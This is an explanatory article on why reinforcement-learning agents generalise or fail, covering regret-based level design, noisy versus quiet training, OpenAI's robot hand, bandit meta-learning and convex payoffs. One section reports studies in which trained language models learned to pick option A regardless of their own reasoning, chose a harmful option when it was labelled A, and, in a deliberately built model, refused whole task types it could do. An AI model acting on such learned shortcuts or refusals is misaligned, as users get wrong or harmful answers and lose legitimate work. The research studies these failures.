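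Training an agent on the levels where it gets the lowest return, instead of the highest regret, does not work. The agent always gets a return of 0 when the cheese is walled off, so a program searching for low returns picks these impossible mazes, and the agent learns nothing from them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner task, for most training mixes about 80% of the levels the program collected were impossible, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. Impossible mazes have zero regret, so a search for high regret avoids them.

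### How the training methods choose levels

The standard method, *domain randomisation*, draws a batch of random levels from a fixed distribution, lets the agent play them, updates the policy and repeats. In these experiments a batch had 256 levels, so a 1% share meant two or three distinguishing levels per batch. Over 200 million steps the agent played about 1.6 million levels. Even at a 0.1% share, about 1,600 of these were distinguishing levels, but they had little effect on the average reward that training was raising.

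*Regret-based environment design* adds a second program, the adversary, that searches for levels where the agent's regret is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two versions.

Robust prioritised level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels. On about two turns out of three, it draws new levels from the same distribution as domain randomisation and has the agent play them without learning, to estimate its regret. On the other turns, it trains the agent on levels from the store, favouring those with the highest regret. New levels with high regret replace stored levels with low regret. So if the mouse ignores the cheese, distinguishing levels build up in the store until the mouse learns to look for it.

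The second version, ACCEL, also makes 12 small random changes to each level it has just used, and stores the result if its regret is high. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. For example, in the corner task they moved walls and the mouse's starting point but left the cheese where it was. ACCEL therefore had to come across a distinguishing level before it could make more of them.

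Both versions require a value for the best possible return in a level. The researchers either calculated it exactly, which is feasible in a small maze, or used the highest return the agent had achieved in that level.

### Results in three mazes

All three tasks used mazes on a 13-by-13 grid. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% and also tried 0% and 100%.

| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share at which domain randomisation worked |
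|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the third task, the mouse needed a key for each chest and got a reward only for opening chests. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so gathering every key was a good strategy. Distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so most of the keys were useless.

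Below these shares, agents trained with domain randomisation still did well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels, they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. They had kept their skills, so this failure was goal misgeneralisation.

With the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exactly calculated regret worked in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. The other combinations each failed below some share. At a share of zero, the adversary had no distinguishing levels to find, but a version of ACCEL that could move the cheese still worked.

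Regret-based training took nearly twice as long on the same hardware, because the agent also plays some levels only to estimate its regret. But the extra computing time doesn't explain the advantage. In the dish task, domain randomisation slowly overcame the problem at a share of 0.1% when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, it was still less reliable after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million.

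The shares in the table are not general thresholds, because the share needed depends on how much more easily the agent picks up the proxy goal than the intended one. In the dish task, the researchers deliberately made the proxy goal easy to learn by repeating the dish's position in six layers of the agent's input, while the cheese appeared in one. When the dish also appeared in only one layer, even domain randomisation did fairly well with small shares. Designers will rarely know in advance how much easier the proxy goal is to learn.

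The keys and chests task was the one clear exception. When ACCEL had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own record, it did worse than domain randomisation. Suppose the mouse could open three chests in a level with many keys, but has only ever opened one because it wastes time on keys. Its best result equals its usual result, so its estimated regret is 0 although its true regret is large. In a level with many chests, it might usually open two and once have opened three, so its estimated regret is higher. The adversary therefore keeps choosing levels where the mouse learns nothing about the proxy goal. The Q-learning agents that gave up on an arm with variable rewards had a similar problem, because they also had no record of how high that arm's rewards could be.

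### More levels, or different ones

Training on many levels does solve a different problem. With too few, an agent can memorise each one. Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, trained agents on 200 levels each of 16 games, including CoinRun. From an agent's internal state alone, a simple classifier could then tell which of the 200 levels it was in 49% of the time, when guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time. The agents can use this to learn a separate routine for each level. Garcin and colleagues use a known upper bound on the resulting drop in performance on new levels:

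$$\text{drop} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I}$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $I$ measures how much the policy's behaviour reveals about which level it is in, and $D$ depends on the range of possible returns. If $I$ stays the same, quadrupling the number of levels halves the bound.

But the bound compares training levels with new levels from the same distribution. A mouse that always runs to the corner does as well in new mazes as in training ones, as long as the cheese is usually there. Langosco and colleagues even list ordinary variety as a precondition for goal misgeneralisation. Without it, the agent tends to memorise sequences of moves and fails in new levels whatever its goal. The amount of variety therefore matters less than whether some of it separates reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. In CoinRun, 100,000 levels with different obstacles didn't teach the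 agent to pursue the coin, but moving the coin in 2% of levels made a large difference.

Choosing levels by regret also has a drawback. Garcin and colleagues found that existing environment-design methods can shift training far from the levels in which the agent will be used, and that this lowers its performance there. Their own method trains a model to generate new levels that resemble a starting set from the target distribution. On new levels, agents trained this way earned 1.2 times the return of those trained with the next best method. But if only one level in a thousand of the starting set separates the goals, a faithful generator will presumably produce such levels just as rarely, and so could preserve the shortage that regret-based methods are meant to fix.

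### What regret-based training requires

The main attraction of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method is that nobody needs to know the proxy goal beforehand. The method does assume that training can include distinguishing levels. A simulator can often supply them, though in the corner task it helped only if the program could put the cheese somewhere else.

They also assume that the reward is correct in rare levels. Designers are least likely to have checked the reward in those levels, and an adversary that searches for high regret would concentrate training on any mistake. If the reward for a misplaced coin were accidentally negative, for example, regret-based training would teach the agent to avoid such coins more thoroughly than domain randomisation would. A verifier with rare but systematic errors would cause the same problem.

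The evidence so far comes from small grid worlds that the agent sees in full. Even there, maps of the mouse's performance for each position of the cheese showed that some of the methods still failed when the cheese was in certain places.

### Language models that learned to answer "A"

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built an equivalent of CoinRun for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned grade-school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families with GRPO. They used two training sets, and every reward was correct in both. One set had 1,266 questions whose correct answer was always option A, and the other had the same questions with their options shuffled.

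On 135 new questions with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 67% right after training on shuffled options. After training on the set where A was always correct, it got 26% right and chose A 99% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B got 82% right after the first kind of training and 31% after the second. But the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems even after training on the set where A was always correct, so a training set in which solving the problem and choosing A give the same answers does not always teach a model to just choose A.

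The models that chose A could often still do the mathematics. A language-model judge found that in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, the written reasoning supported the correct solution but the model then picked a wrong option. The habit also spread to unrelated questions. On 50 questions about biology, logic and other subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, up from 27%. Mishra and colleagues also gave the same model one question with a harmful option and an honest one. It chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B.

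Another 200 steps of training on shuffled options repaired some models but not others. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time on the unrelated questions. GRPO may slow this repair. If a model chooses A 99% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight attempts will be all As. When the correct answer is C, all eight fail and the group produces no update on correctness, even though the model's regret on such a question is as high as it can be. Estimating regret from the model's best past attempt wouldn't help, because that attempt also failed.

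Training on several kinds of task doesn't remove the problem if none of them separates the goals. Barzdukas and colleagues showed this with models they had deliberately set up to fail. They first trained a small Gemma model to imitate two characters equally often. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. The questions were identical apart from their labels. Reinforcement learning on the A questions then raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the B questions fell from 40% to zero because the model always answered as Alice.

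In a larger version with six kinds of task, training on any three taught the model to refuse the other three. This shows that a model can earn high rewards on several kinds of task and still fail completely on the rest, even when it is able to do them. It isn't evidence of how often such tendencies arise naturally, because the researchers built them in.

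## Quiet, noisy and randomised training worlds

An agent with the right goal can still fail if the world it works in is less predictable than the one it trained in. Engineers usually try to prevent this by making training as similar as possible to the conditions of use. But *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) reports that in several simple video games with transition noise, agents trained without the noise did better than agents trained with it. The name comes from tennis, where a player may master the strokes faster indoors than on a windy court.

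### Adding noise to the rules of a game

Bono and colleagues wrote small versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout in which a program could list every possible state. They then calculated the *transition function*, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. Ordinary Pac-Man already has some transition noise because the ghosts move at random, but most next states have a probability of zero. To make the game noisier, the researchers added a random number $\delta$ to every probability $p$ and rescaled the results so that they summed to 1:

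$$T_\delta = \frac{|S|\,p + \delta}{|S| + \sum \delta}$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, and each $\delta$ comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Multiplying $p$ by $|S|$ keeps the legal moves likely, because thousands of small additions would otherwise outweigh them. The noise had a spread of 0.1 in the low-noise games and 0.5 in the high-noise games, and the researchers drew new random numbers before every game.

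As printed, the formula can produce negative probabilities. If the program sets these to zero, and the two spreads are standard deviations, about 4% of moves in the low-noise games and 17% in the high-noise games lead to a state chosen roughly at random. MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* describes the effect in Pac-Man as ghosts teleporting to other squares.

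The researchers compared two agents in each noisy game, one trained in that game and the other in the original. They used 33 variants of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout, which differed in the board, the noise level and the behaviour of the ghosts or the opposing paddle.

The agents learned by Q-learning or by SARSA, which updates each estimate using the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. Both methods kept a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes and played 10 test games after every 10 episodes. Bono and colleagues averaged the results over 500 agents per condition, so a lucky random seed is unlikely to explain the differences.

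### Where quiet training won and where it lost

On the hardest Pac-Man board, agents trained without noise did better than those trained with it at both noise levels, regardless of learning method or exploration strategy. They also did better in many settings on the two easier boards. In Pong and Breakout, they did at least as well as the agents trained with noise.

The effect also appeared when the researchers made more meaningful changes to the game. Agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against the teleporting ones. The advantage was smaller in Pong, where the researchers changed how far the opposing paddle followed the ball. MIT News reports that quiet training also gave better results in a version of Pac-Man where the ghosts moved up and down more often than sideways.

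In other cases the quiet-trained agent lost. To find out why, Bono and colleagues recorded which combinations of state and action each agent had tried. The two agents had mostly tried the same combinations in games where the quiet-trained agent won, but in games where it lost, many combinations had been tried by only one of them. An agent that learns from a table has no information about a combination it has never tried, so it can only choose an action arbitrarily when noise puts it in an unfamiliar state.

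The paper also reports that this difference in exploration correlates with the quiet-trained agent's lead, at 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. A positive correlation would mean that the quiet-trained agent did better when the two explored differently, but the comparison of won and lost games suggests the opposite, so the sign is probably a mistake. Even with the sign reversed, the correlations would not prove that exploration caused the lead, since noise affects both what an agent explores and how well it learns.

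### Faster learning or a better policy?

No agent can do better on average in the noisy game than one that has found the best policy for it. So if an agent trained in the quiet game really does better there on average than the agent trained with noise, the noise-trained agent had not found the best policy.

One reason is that an agent with a table can't apply what it learns in one state to a similar state, and 1,000 episodes give it little experience of most states. Another is the fixed learning rate of 0.05. At this rate, each estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation about 16% of that of the results it learns from, by the earlier formula for the variance of a Q-learning estimate. Transition noise makes those results more variable, so the estimates become less accurate. Training for longer would not remove this error unless the learning rate also fell.

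The agent trained in the quiet game loses little by never having seen the noise. A random jump can land almost anywhere, whatever the agent has just done, so it adds about the same amount to the value of every action. The best move in the quiet game is therefore usually the best move in the noisy one, although distant consequences matter less in the noisy game because a jump may happen first.

Ghosts with a fixed habit are a better test because an agent can learn something useful by training against them. Quiet training worked better in that case too, so the noise-trained agents had apparently not yet learned to exploit the habit.

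All this suggests that the effect is about how well an agent learns with a limited budget and a particular method, not about the best policy it could reach. The researchers could check this directly because they have the full transition function, which would let them calculate the best policy for each noisy game and measure how far each agent falls short of it. Their supplement gives the two agents' regrets only as a ratio, which doesn't show whether both agents were close to the best policy or far from it.

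In the supplement, Bono and colleagues also repeated the Pac-Man experiments with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. They trained 50 agents for 10,000 episodes each and report the same pattern, but not the size of the differences. The effect is therefore probably not limited to agents that use tables. But 10,000 episodes is still little training for a neural network, and they list deep reinforcement learning among the areas where their conclusions need further testing.

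### A robot hand trained in ever more varied simulations

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used only simulation to train a robot hand with five fingers and 20 motor-driven joints to handle a Rubik's Cube. OpenAI made the simulations as varied as the policy could cope with. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to learn how to turn them without dropping the cube.

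A policy trained in a single simulation is likely to fail on a real robot, because no simulation gets every detail of friction, weight and delay right. When the training images weren't varied, the separate network that located the cube in camera images misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4° in simulation but 129° in reality. With variation, the errors were 7° and 8°.

*Domain randomisation* means drawing the properties of each simulation at random, so that the real world may fall somewhere within the range. Engineers previously had to choose the ranges by hand. Akkaya and colleagues automated this with a method called *automatic domain randomisation*, which gives every property, such as gravity or the size of the cube, a lower and an upper limit. At first the two limits are equal, so that all the simulations are alike. The program then repeats these steps:

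1. Pick one property at random and set it to its lower or upper limit. Draw all the others from their current ranges.
2. Let the policy try the task, and record how many goals it achieves.
3. After enough attempts at that limit, average the results. If the average is above a high threshold, move the limit outwards a little. If it is below a low threshold, move it back.

Alongside these tests, the policy also trains on simulations in which every property takes a value from its current range. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², although it is always 9.8 for the real hand.

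The researchers first tested the method on an easier task, turning a block to a series of target positions. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. The table shows average successes over 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones. The widths are averages calculated from the paper's entropy figures, with the narrowest automatic ranges set to 1.

| How the ranges were chosen | Width of the ranges | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
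|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 13.8 days of training | at most 1.7 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, after 0.6 days | 1 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatically, after 4.4 days | 2.1 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatically, after 13.8 days | 2.7 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, much longer training | 3.6 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

In most rows, the effect of wider ranges is mixed with that of longer training, because the ranges grew as training went on. The fairest comparison is between the two policies that trained for 13.8 days with the same settings. The one with hand-picked ranges did slightly better in simulation but had only a fifth as many successes on the real hand. The test simulations used those same hand-picked ranges, so scores in them were a poor predictor of performance on the real hand.

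For the Rubik's Cube, the researchers had the hand apply a fixed scramble of 26 turns to a solved cube, which is as hard as solving the cube from that scramble. Over 10 real trials, the best policy completed the whole scramble in 20% and at least half of it in 60%. To do this, it needed a cube with sensors that reported how far each face had turned. When the policy relied on cameras for that information, it completed half the scramble in 20% of trials and never the whole of it. A policy trained with manually chosen ranges never completed half the scramble.

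In another experiment, Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch on the block task, with fixed ranges taken from different stages of the automatic method. Policies with wider fixed ranges took longer to learn. The policy whose ranges started at zero and widened gradually learned much faster than any of them. As in the indoor-training effect, a quiet start sped up learning, but the policy needed the later variety to prepare it for the real hand.

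### Learning during a single attempt

A policy can cope with varied simulations by finding one way of moving that works tolerably in all of them, or by working out which conditions it is in and adjusting. The second approach requires memory. OpenAI's policy had memory because it used a recurrent network, which carries information from each step to the next. Its parameters stayed fixed after training, so any learning during an attempt had to take place in this memory. Training a system to learn in this way is called *meta-learning*, or learning to learn.

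The researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand tried to flip the cube 50 times. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds, and later flips got steadily faster until they settled at about 4 seconds each. The researchers averaged only the trials that reached 50 flips, because trials with difficult conditions tend to end early and including them could exaggerate the speedup.

They then erased the policy's memory after the tenth and thirtieth flips. Each time, the next flip took longer and the hand sped up again afterwards. When they changed the simulated physics but kept the memory, the hand also slowed down, and it dropped the cube more often than after a memory erasure, presumably because it was still acting on outdated information. When they disabled a joint partway through, failures rose sharply and then gradually became rarer, but the policy never did as well as one whose joint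 had been broken from the start.

The memory also contained information about the simulation. A small separate network used only the memory to predict whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was close to chance at the start but rose above 80% within a few seconds. In the Rubik's Cube task, its predictions of the cube's mass were little better than chance. Akkaya and colleagues think mass mattered less in this task because the hand turned the cube slowly, whereas it tossed the block.

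On the block task, the network predicted the block's size with 68% accuracy from the memory of the policy trained on the narrowest ranges, and with 83% accuracy from the memory of a policy trained on much wider ones. This fits the idea that variety teaches a policy to identify its surroundings, although the second policy had also trained for much longer.

### When a fixed routine is the better strategy

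Variety does not always produce an agent that adapts. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) used a two-armed bandit to work out when it should. One arm always gives a reward of 0. The other gives rewards that vary around an average, $\mu$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_l$. At the start of each "life" of the agent, $\mu$ is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of $\sigma_p$, and it stays fixed for all $T$ pulls in that life.

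The variety between lives is therefore $\sigma_p$, and the noise within a life is $\sigma_l$. The agent has to decide how many pulls, $n$, to spend on testing the variable arm before settling on whichever arm looks better. Its expected total reward is

$$-n + (T-n)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mu \; p(\hat\mu > 0)\big]$$

where $\hat\mu$ is its estimate of $\mu$ after the test. Each test pull costs 1 on average. The second term is the gain from the remaining pulls, because the agent keeps the variable arm only if its estimate is above zero and otherwise collects 0. Some values calculated from this model show how the best $n$ depends on all three quantities:

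| Variety between lives ($\sigma_p$) | Noise within a life ($\sigma_l$) | Pulls per life ($T$) | Best number of test pulls | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 4 | 27 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,000 | about 85 | 81 |

In the first row, the variable arm is almost never the better one, so testing it isn't worthwhile. In the third row, it is better in 31% of lives, and an agent that knew which lives those were would earn about 40 per life. But with so much noise, 100 pulls are too few to find out, so the best strategy is to take the steady arm every time. With ten times as many pulls, testing becomes worthwhile again. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that fixed routines suit both behaviour that always works and behaviour that would take too long to learn.

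The researchers trained recurrent networks on bandits with many combinations of variety and noise to see whether training finds these strategies. The networks received their last action, its reward and the time, and as with the robot hand, they could learn during a life only through their memory. Their behaviour largely matched the calculation. Some networks tested the variable arm and then chose, while others had learned to pick the steady arm whatever happened. The boundary between the two strategies also moved with the length of a life, as predicted.

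An agent that always takes the steady arm looks just like a Q-learning agent caught in the boring areas trap, but it isn't acting on a mistaken estimate. Its strategy earns the most on average over all its lives, even though it earns less than it could in lives where the variable arm is better.

Near the boundary, chance in training determined which strategy an agent learned. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different random seeds on a bandit where testing was slightly better in theory. Some never tried the variable arm, and the rest explored it. The two strategies earn nearly the same there, while mixtures of them earn less, so training can settle on either one. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks behaved much alike.

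The researchers found a similar pattern in a small maze with three kinds of reward. The smallest was always in the same place, the middle one could be in any of 5 places and the largest in any of 11. Agents trained with short lifetimes always walked to the smallest reward. Those with longer lifetimes searched for the middle one, and those with the longest searched for the largest. The agents didn't adjust these habits when they had more or less time than in training, and they earned less per step. A policy trained on short lifetimes may therefore keep using its fixed routine when it has plenty of time to learn something better.

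### More environments for language-model agents

Researchers now ask the same question about language-model agents, which use software tools, search the web or write code. Their context serves as a memory, since it holds the text of everything they have done and seen so far in a task. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that these agents need many environments as well as many tasks. An agent trained on a thousand requests to one airline's booking system learns that system's rules. If the same requests are spread over a hundred systems with different rules, the agent also practises working out what the rules are. In the paper's terms, training on one system maximises performance in a single environment, while training on many maximises the average across environments. These two objectives can lead to different policies whenever the differences between environments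 affect the reward.

Several recent experiments support this. *RLVE* (2025) trained four models on collections of automatically checked reasoning environments and tested them on 50 environments not used in training. Larger collections gave better results for every model. Even one environment can generate unlimited problems, so a shortage of data doesn't explain why the smaller collections did worse.

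*Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of tool-using environments in steps from 0 to 1,978. The average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with large gains up to 500 environments and smaller ones after that. The gains were uneven, from 7.0% to 47.0% on one web-search test and from 4.8% to 19.9% on a database test. The baseline model had no training environments, so part of the total gain must come from training on such tasks at all. The continued rise from 10 environments to 100 and then 500 is better evidence that variety helps.

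*EnvFactory* (2026) trained three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 50, 75 and 85 environments. They also improved with each increase, though the second gain was smaller. The largest pool had only 2,575 tasks, but training on it gave better results on a test of multi-step tool use than rival training sets with far more tasks. *EnvScaler* (2026) also reports gains from training in synthetic tool environments, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. However, it suggests that small models are more easily thrown off by noisy rewards and learn strategies that work poorly in new environments.

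The kind of environment also matters. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training Llama 3.1-8B on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training it on 20,000 synthetic exercises of four types, such as predicting a program's output or working out its input. The model trained on synthetic exercises did better on mathematics tests and was more likely to solve a programming problem at least once in ten attempts. The two sets differ in more than their variety, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from having four types of exercise.

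*EnvHarness* (2026) compared different ways of choosing environments while keeping their number equal. Its agent's parameters stay fixed, and it improves by writing down skills to look up later. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the agent scored 52.13 after learning from 300 environments taken unchanged from existing benchmarks, and 50.37 after learning from 300 newly generated ones. It did better than both with environments adjusted to target its current weaknesses. Targeting weaknesses is therefore a more efficient way to add useful variety than adding environments at random.

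These experiments change how many environments an agent trains in, or which ones. They don't compare quiet and noisy versions of the same environment, so it remains unknown whether language-model agents show an indoor-training effect.

### Variation that an agent can detect and use

The findings on Pac-Man and the robot hand are compatible because the two kinds of variation gave the agents different things to learn. The size of the simulated cube stayed the same throughout an attempt, affected how the hand should move, and became apparent within seconds, so a policy with memory could measure it and adjust the hand's movements. In Pac-Man, one random jump is almost no help in predicting the next, so even an agent with memory could do little about the jumps except play slightly more cautiously.

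Memory doesn't help an agent if the attempt ends too soon, as Lange and Sprekeler's third row shows. The same calculation applies to language-model agents. If a tool uses an unfamiliar date format, a single error message may be enough to reveal it, and training with many different tools can teach the agent to look for such messages. If the tool fails at random, the agent may need dozens of calls to learn how often it fails. In a task that allows only five calls, it would therefore do better to follow a fixed rule, such as trying the tool twice and then using something else.

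The amount of training determines how much variation an agent can use. Bono and colleagues' agents had 1,000 games each. OpenAI's policy for the Rubik's Cube accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months, and the researchers still expected that a policy trained from scratch on wide enough ranges of variation might never begin to improve, because it would succeed too rarely to learn from its rewards. Starting in a quiet world and adding variation as the agent improves avoids much of this problem. Bono and colleagues did not test such a schedule, which would show whether their quiet-trained agents could improve further with some practice in the noisy game.

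Variation in training prepares an agent only for the kinds of change it includes. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes in the starting state, the agent's observations, the way its actions are carried out, the transitions and the reward. In the benchmarks they reviewed and in their own small grid worlds, no method did best under all the changes tested. A robot hand that can handle a heavier cube may still fail when a camera moves. Varying the physics also doesn't determine which goal an agent learns, since a mouse could practise on many kinds of floor and still run to the corner.

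## When a convex response turns variability into a gain

Varied simulations prepared OpenAI's robot hand for the real world, but the hand did not need real-world conditions to keep varying. *Antifragility* (Taleb, 2011) makes the stronger claim that some systems do better on average under varying conditions than under constant ones. Taleb called these systems antifragile because he could find no existing word for the opposite of fragile. He traced the property to a convex response, a curve that bends upward so that the system gains more from a favourable change than it loses from an equal unfavourable one.

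### Jensen's inequality

Taleb illustrates the effect with a die. The average roll is 3.5, and the square of 3.5 is 12.25. But if the payoff is the square of each roll, the average payoff is 15.17. Squaring is a convex function, and *Jensen's inequality* holds for every convex function $f$ and every random input $X$:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)] \ge f(\mathbb{E}[X])$$

This is because a convex curve never falls below the straight line that touches it at the average input. The line's average height over all the inputs equals its height at the average input, where it meets the curve, so the curve's average height must be at least its height at that point. For a concave function, which bends downward, the inequality is reversed. In Taleb's example, a grandmother's health is concave in temperature because two hours at 70°F are better for her than one hour at 0°F and one at 140°F.

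For small variations, the size of the effect is approximately

$$\mathbb{E} f(X) \approx f(m) + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(m)\,s^2$$

where $m$ is the mean of the input, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $f''(m)$ measures how sharply the curve bends at the mean. The formula comes from replacing the curve near $m$ with a parabola. The parabola's sloping term averages to zero because the input is above and below its mean by equal amounts on average, and only the bend remains. A die has a variance of 2.92 and squaring has an $f''$ of 2, so the gain is 2.92, which is the whole difference between 12.25 and 15.17. The formula is exact here because the curve really is a parabola. On other curves it becomes unreliable once the variation reaches parts that bend differently.

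### Fragility as a response to dispersion

Jensen's inequality concerns only the average, and a good average can include rare disasters. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, therefore define fragility through the worst outcomes. They choose a centre $\Omega$ and a breaking point $K$ below it, and calculate the shortfall

$$\xi = \int_{-\infty}^{K} (\Omega - x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

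where $p(x)$ is the probability density of the outcome $x$. This adds up how far outcomes lie below the centre, weighted by their probability, but counts only those worse than $K$. Fragility is the rate at which $\xi$ rises as outcomes below the centre become more spread out. For example, if outcomes follow a normal distribution around 0 and the breaking point is −3, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the shortfall from 0.0044 to 0.26, almost 60 times as much.

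When an outcome depends on an outside stress, the harm can grow faster than the stress. A cup, for example, survives thousands of light knocks but breaks under one heavy one. Taleb and Douady prove that a response that is concave on the loss side and straight elsewhere makes the outcome more fragile than the stress itself, provided the breaking point is far enough out. For a normally distributed stress, about 1.6 standard deviations below the mean is far enough.

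Under the 2012 definition, an antifragile payoff must gain from dispersion on the good side and also have limited sensitivity to it on the bad side, so antifragility is not the mirror image of fragility. Suppose the payoff is $2x^3$ when $x$ is positive and $x^3$ when it is negative, and $x$ is equally likely to be $+s$ or $-s$. Raising $s$ from 1 to 3 raises the average payoff from 0.5 to 13.5, but it also raises the loss in the bad case from 1 to 27. Because this payoff benefits from variability on average, it is antifragile under Taleb's 2011 definition, but it is fragile under the 2012 one. *Working With Convex Responses* (Taleb and West, 2022) defines antifragility locally, as a beneficial convex response within some range.

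Taleb and Douady also give a test for curvature that doesn't require a probability distribution. In their example, a government expects unemployment of 9% and a deficit of 200 billion. At 8% the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. Those two deficits average 312.5 billion, so a forecast that ignores fluctuations of one percentage point is too optimistic by 112.5 billion. The same test, using three measurements of a trained agent's score, would show whether the score is convex or concave in, say, the friction under a robot's feet.

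### Choosing after the reward is known

Choice is a common source of convexity. Suppose an agent has two options, one that always pays 1 and another that pays $1+s$ or $1-s$ with equal probability. If the agent finds out which case holds before it chooses, it takes the second option in the good case and the first in the bad case. Its average reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+s) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) = 1 + \tfrac{s}{2}$$

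An agent that has to choose without knowing averages 1 whatever it does, so greater variability is worth nothing to it.

If the second option averaged 0.7 instead of 1, small variations would not help even the informed agent. With $s = 0.2$, the option yields 0.9 or 0.5, and the agent never takes it. With $s = 0.5$, it yields 1.2 or 0.2, and the agent's average reward rises to 1.1. The approximation with $f''$ doesn't work here because the best available reward consists of two straight lines that meet at a corner. All the convexity is at that corner, so variation helps only if it is wide enough to cross the corner.

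The same reasoning applies to tasks with many steps. A fixed policy takes each action in each state with a certain frequency, and its expected return is the sum of those frequencies times the rewards, which is a linear function of the rewards. The best achievable return is the maximum of these functions over all policies, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. For example, if the rewards follow one table half the time and another table the other half, a policy chosen separately for each table earns at least as much as a single policy chosen for their average.

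Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when an agent's reward is a weighted sum over several goals, the best achievable value is convex and piecewise linear in the weights. In one of their examples, three actions score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two goals. With equal weights, the best action earns 1.5. If each goal instead gets all the weight half the time, and the agent knows which goal has it, the agent earns 3 every time, even though the average weights are the same.

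*The Value of Reward Lookahead in Reinforcement Learning* (Merlis, Baudry and Perchet, 2024) compares agents that know only the average rewards with agents that see the actual rewards in advance, as a driver might see the traffic ahead before turning. The advantage of seeing ahead is greatest when rewards are very large but very rare. Suppose ten options each pay 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. An agent that picks blindly averages 1, and an agent that sees the rewards first averages about 9.6. Over a longer task, the ratio of the informed agent's earnings to the other agent's is at most the number of states times the number of actions times the number of steps. Some environments come close to that limit because they let the agent wait at the entrance until it can see a reward coming.

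The result covers variation in rewards but doesn't directly apply to transition noise. A slip at one step changes which states the agent reaches afterwards, so the return is no longer a simple weighted sum of what varies. The agent also has to get the information in time and without giving up too much reward, which was impossible in the short, noisy lifetimes of Lange and Sprekeler's bandit task.

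### Choosing by a noisy estimate

Variation in an agent's estimates can produce a similar gain in estimated value, but not in actual value. Suppose two options are both worth exactly 0, and the agent estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation $s$. The higher estimate averages $s/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56s$. With three such options, the highest estimate averages about $0.85s$. But whichever option the agent picks is still worth 0. In *The Optimizer’s Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) study the disappointment of decision-makers who take such estimates at face value.

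Estimates usually contain both information and error. The table shows what happens when an agent chooses between two options by picking the one with the higher estimate, and their true values vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of the error | Average estimate of the chosen option | Average true value of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
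| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.25 |

Adding error to the estimates makes the chosen option look better but turn out worse. Real differences between the options improve the outcome, because there is nothing to gain from choosing among options that are equally good. One simulation of refugee placement was designed so that no method of assignment could improve employment over random assignment, but methods that relied on a model's predictions still appeared to produce gains of around 60%.

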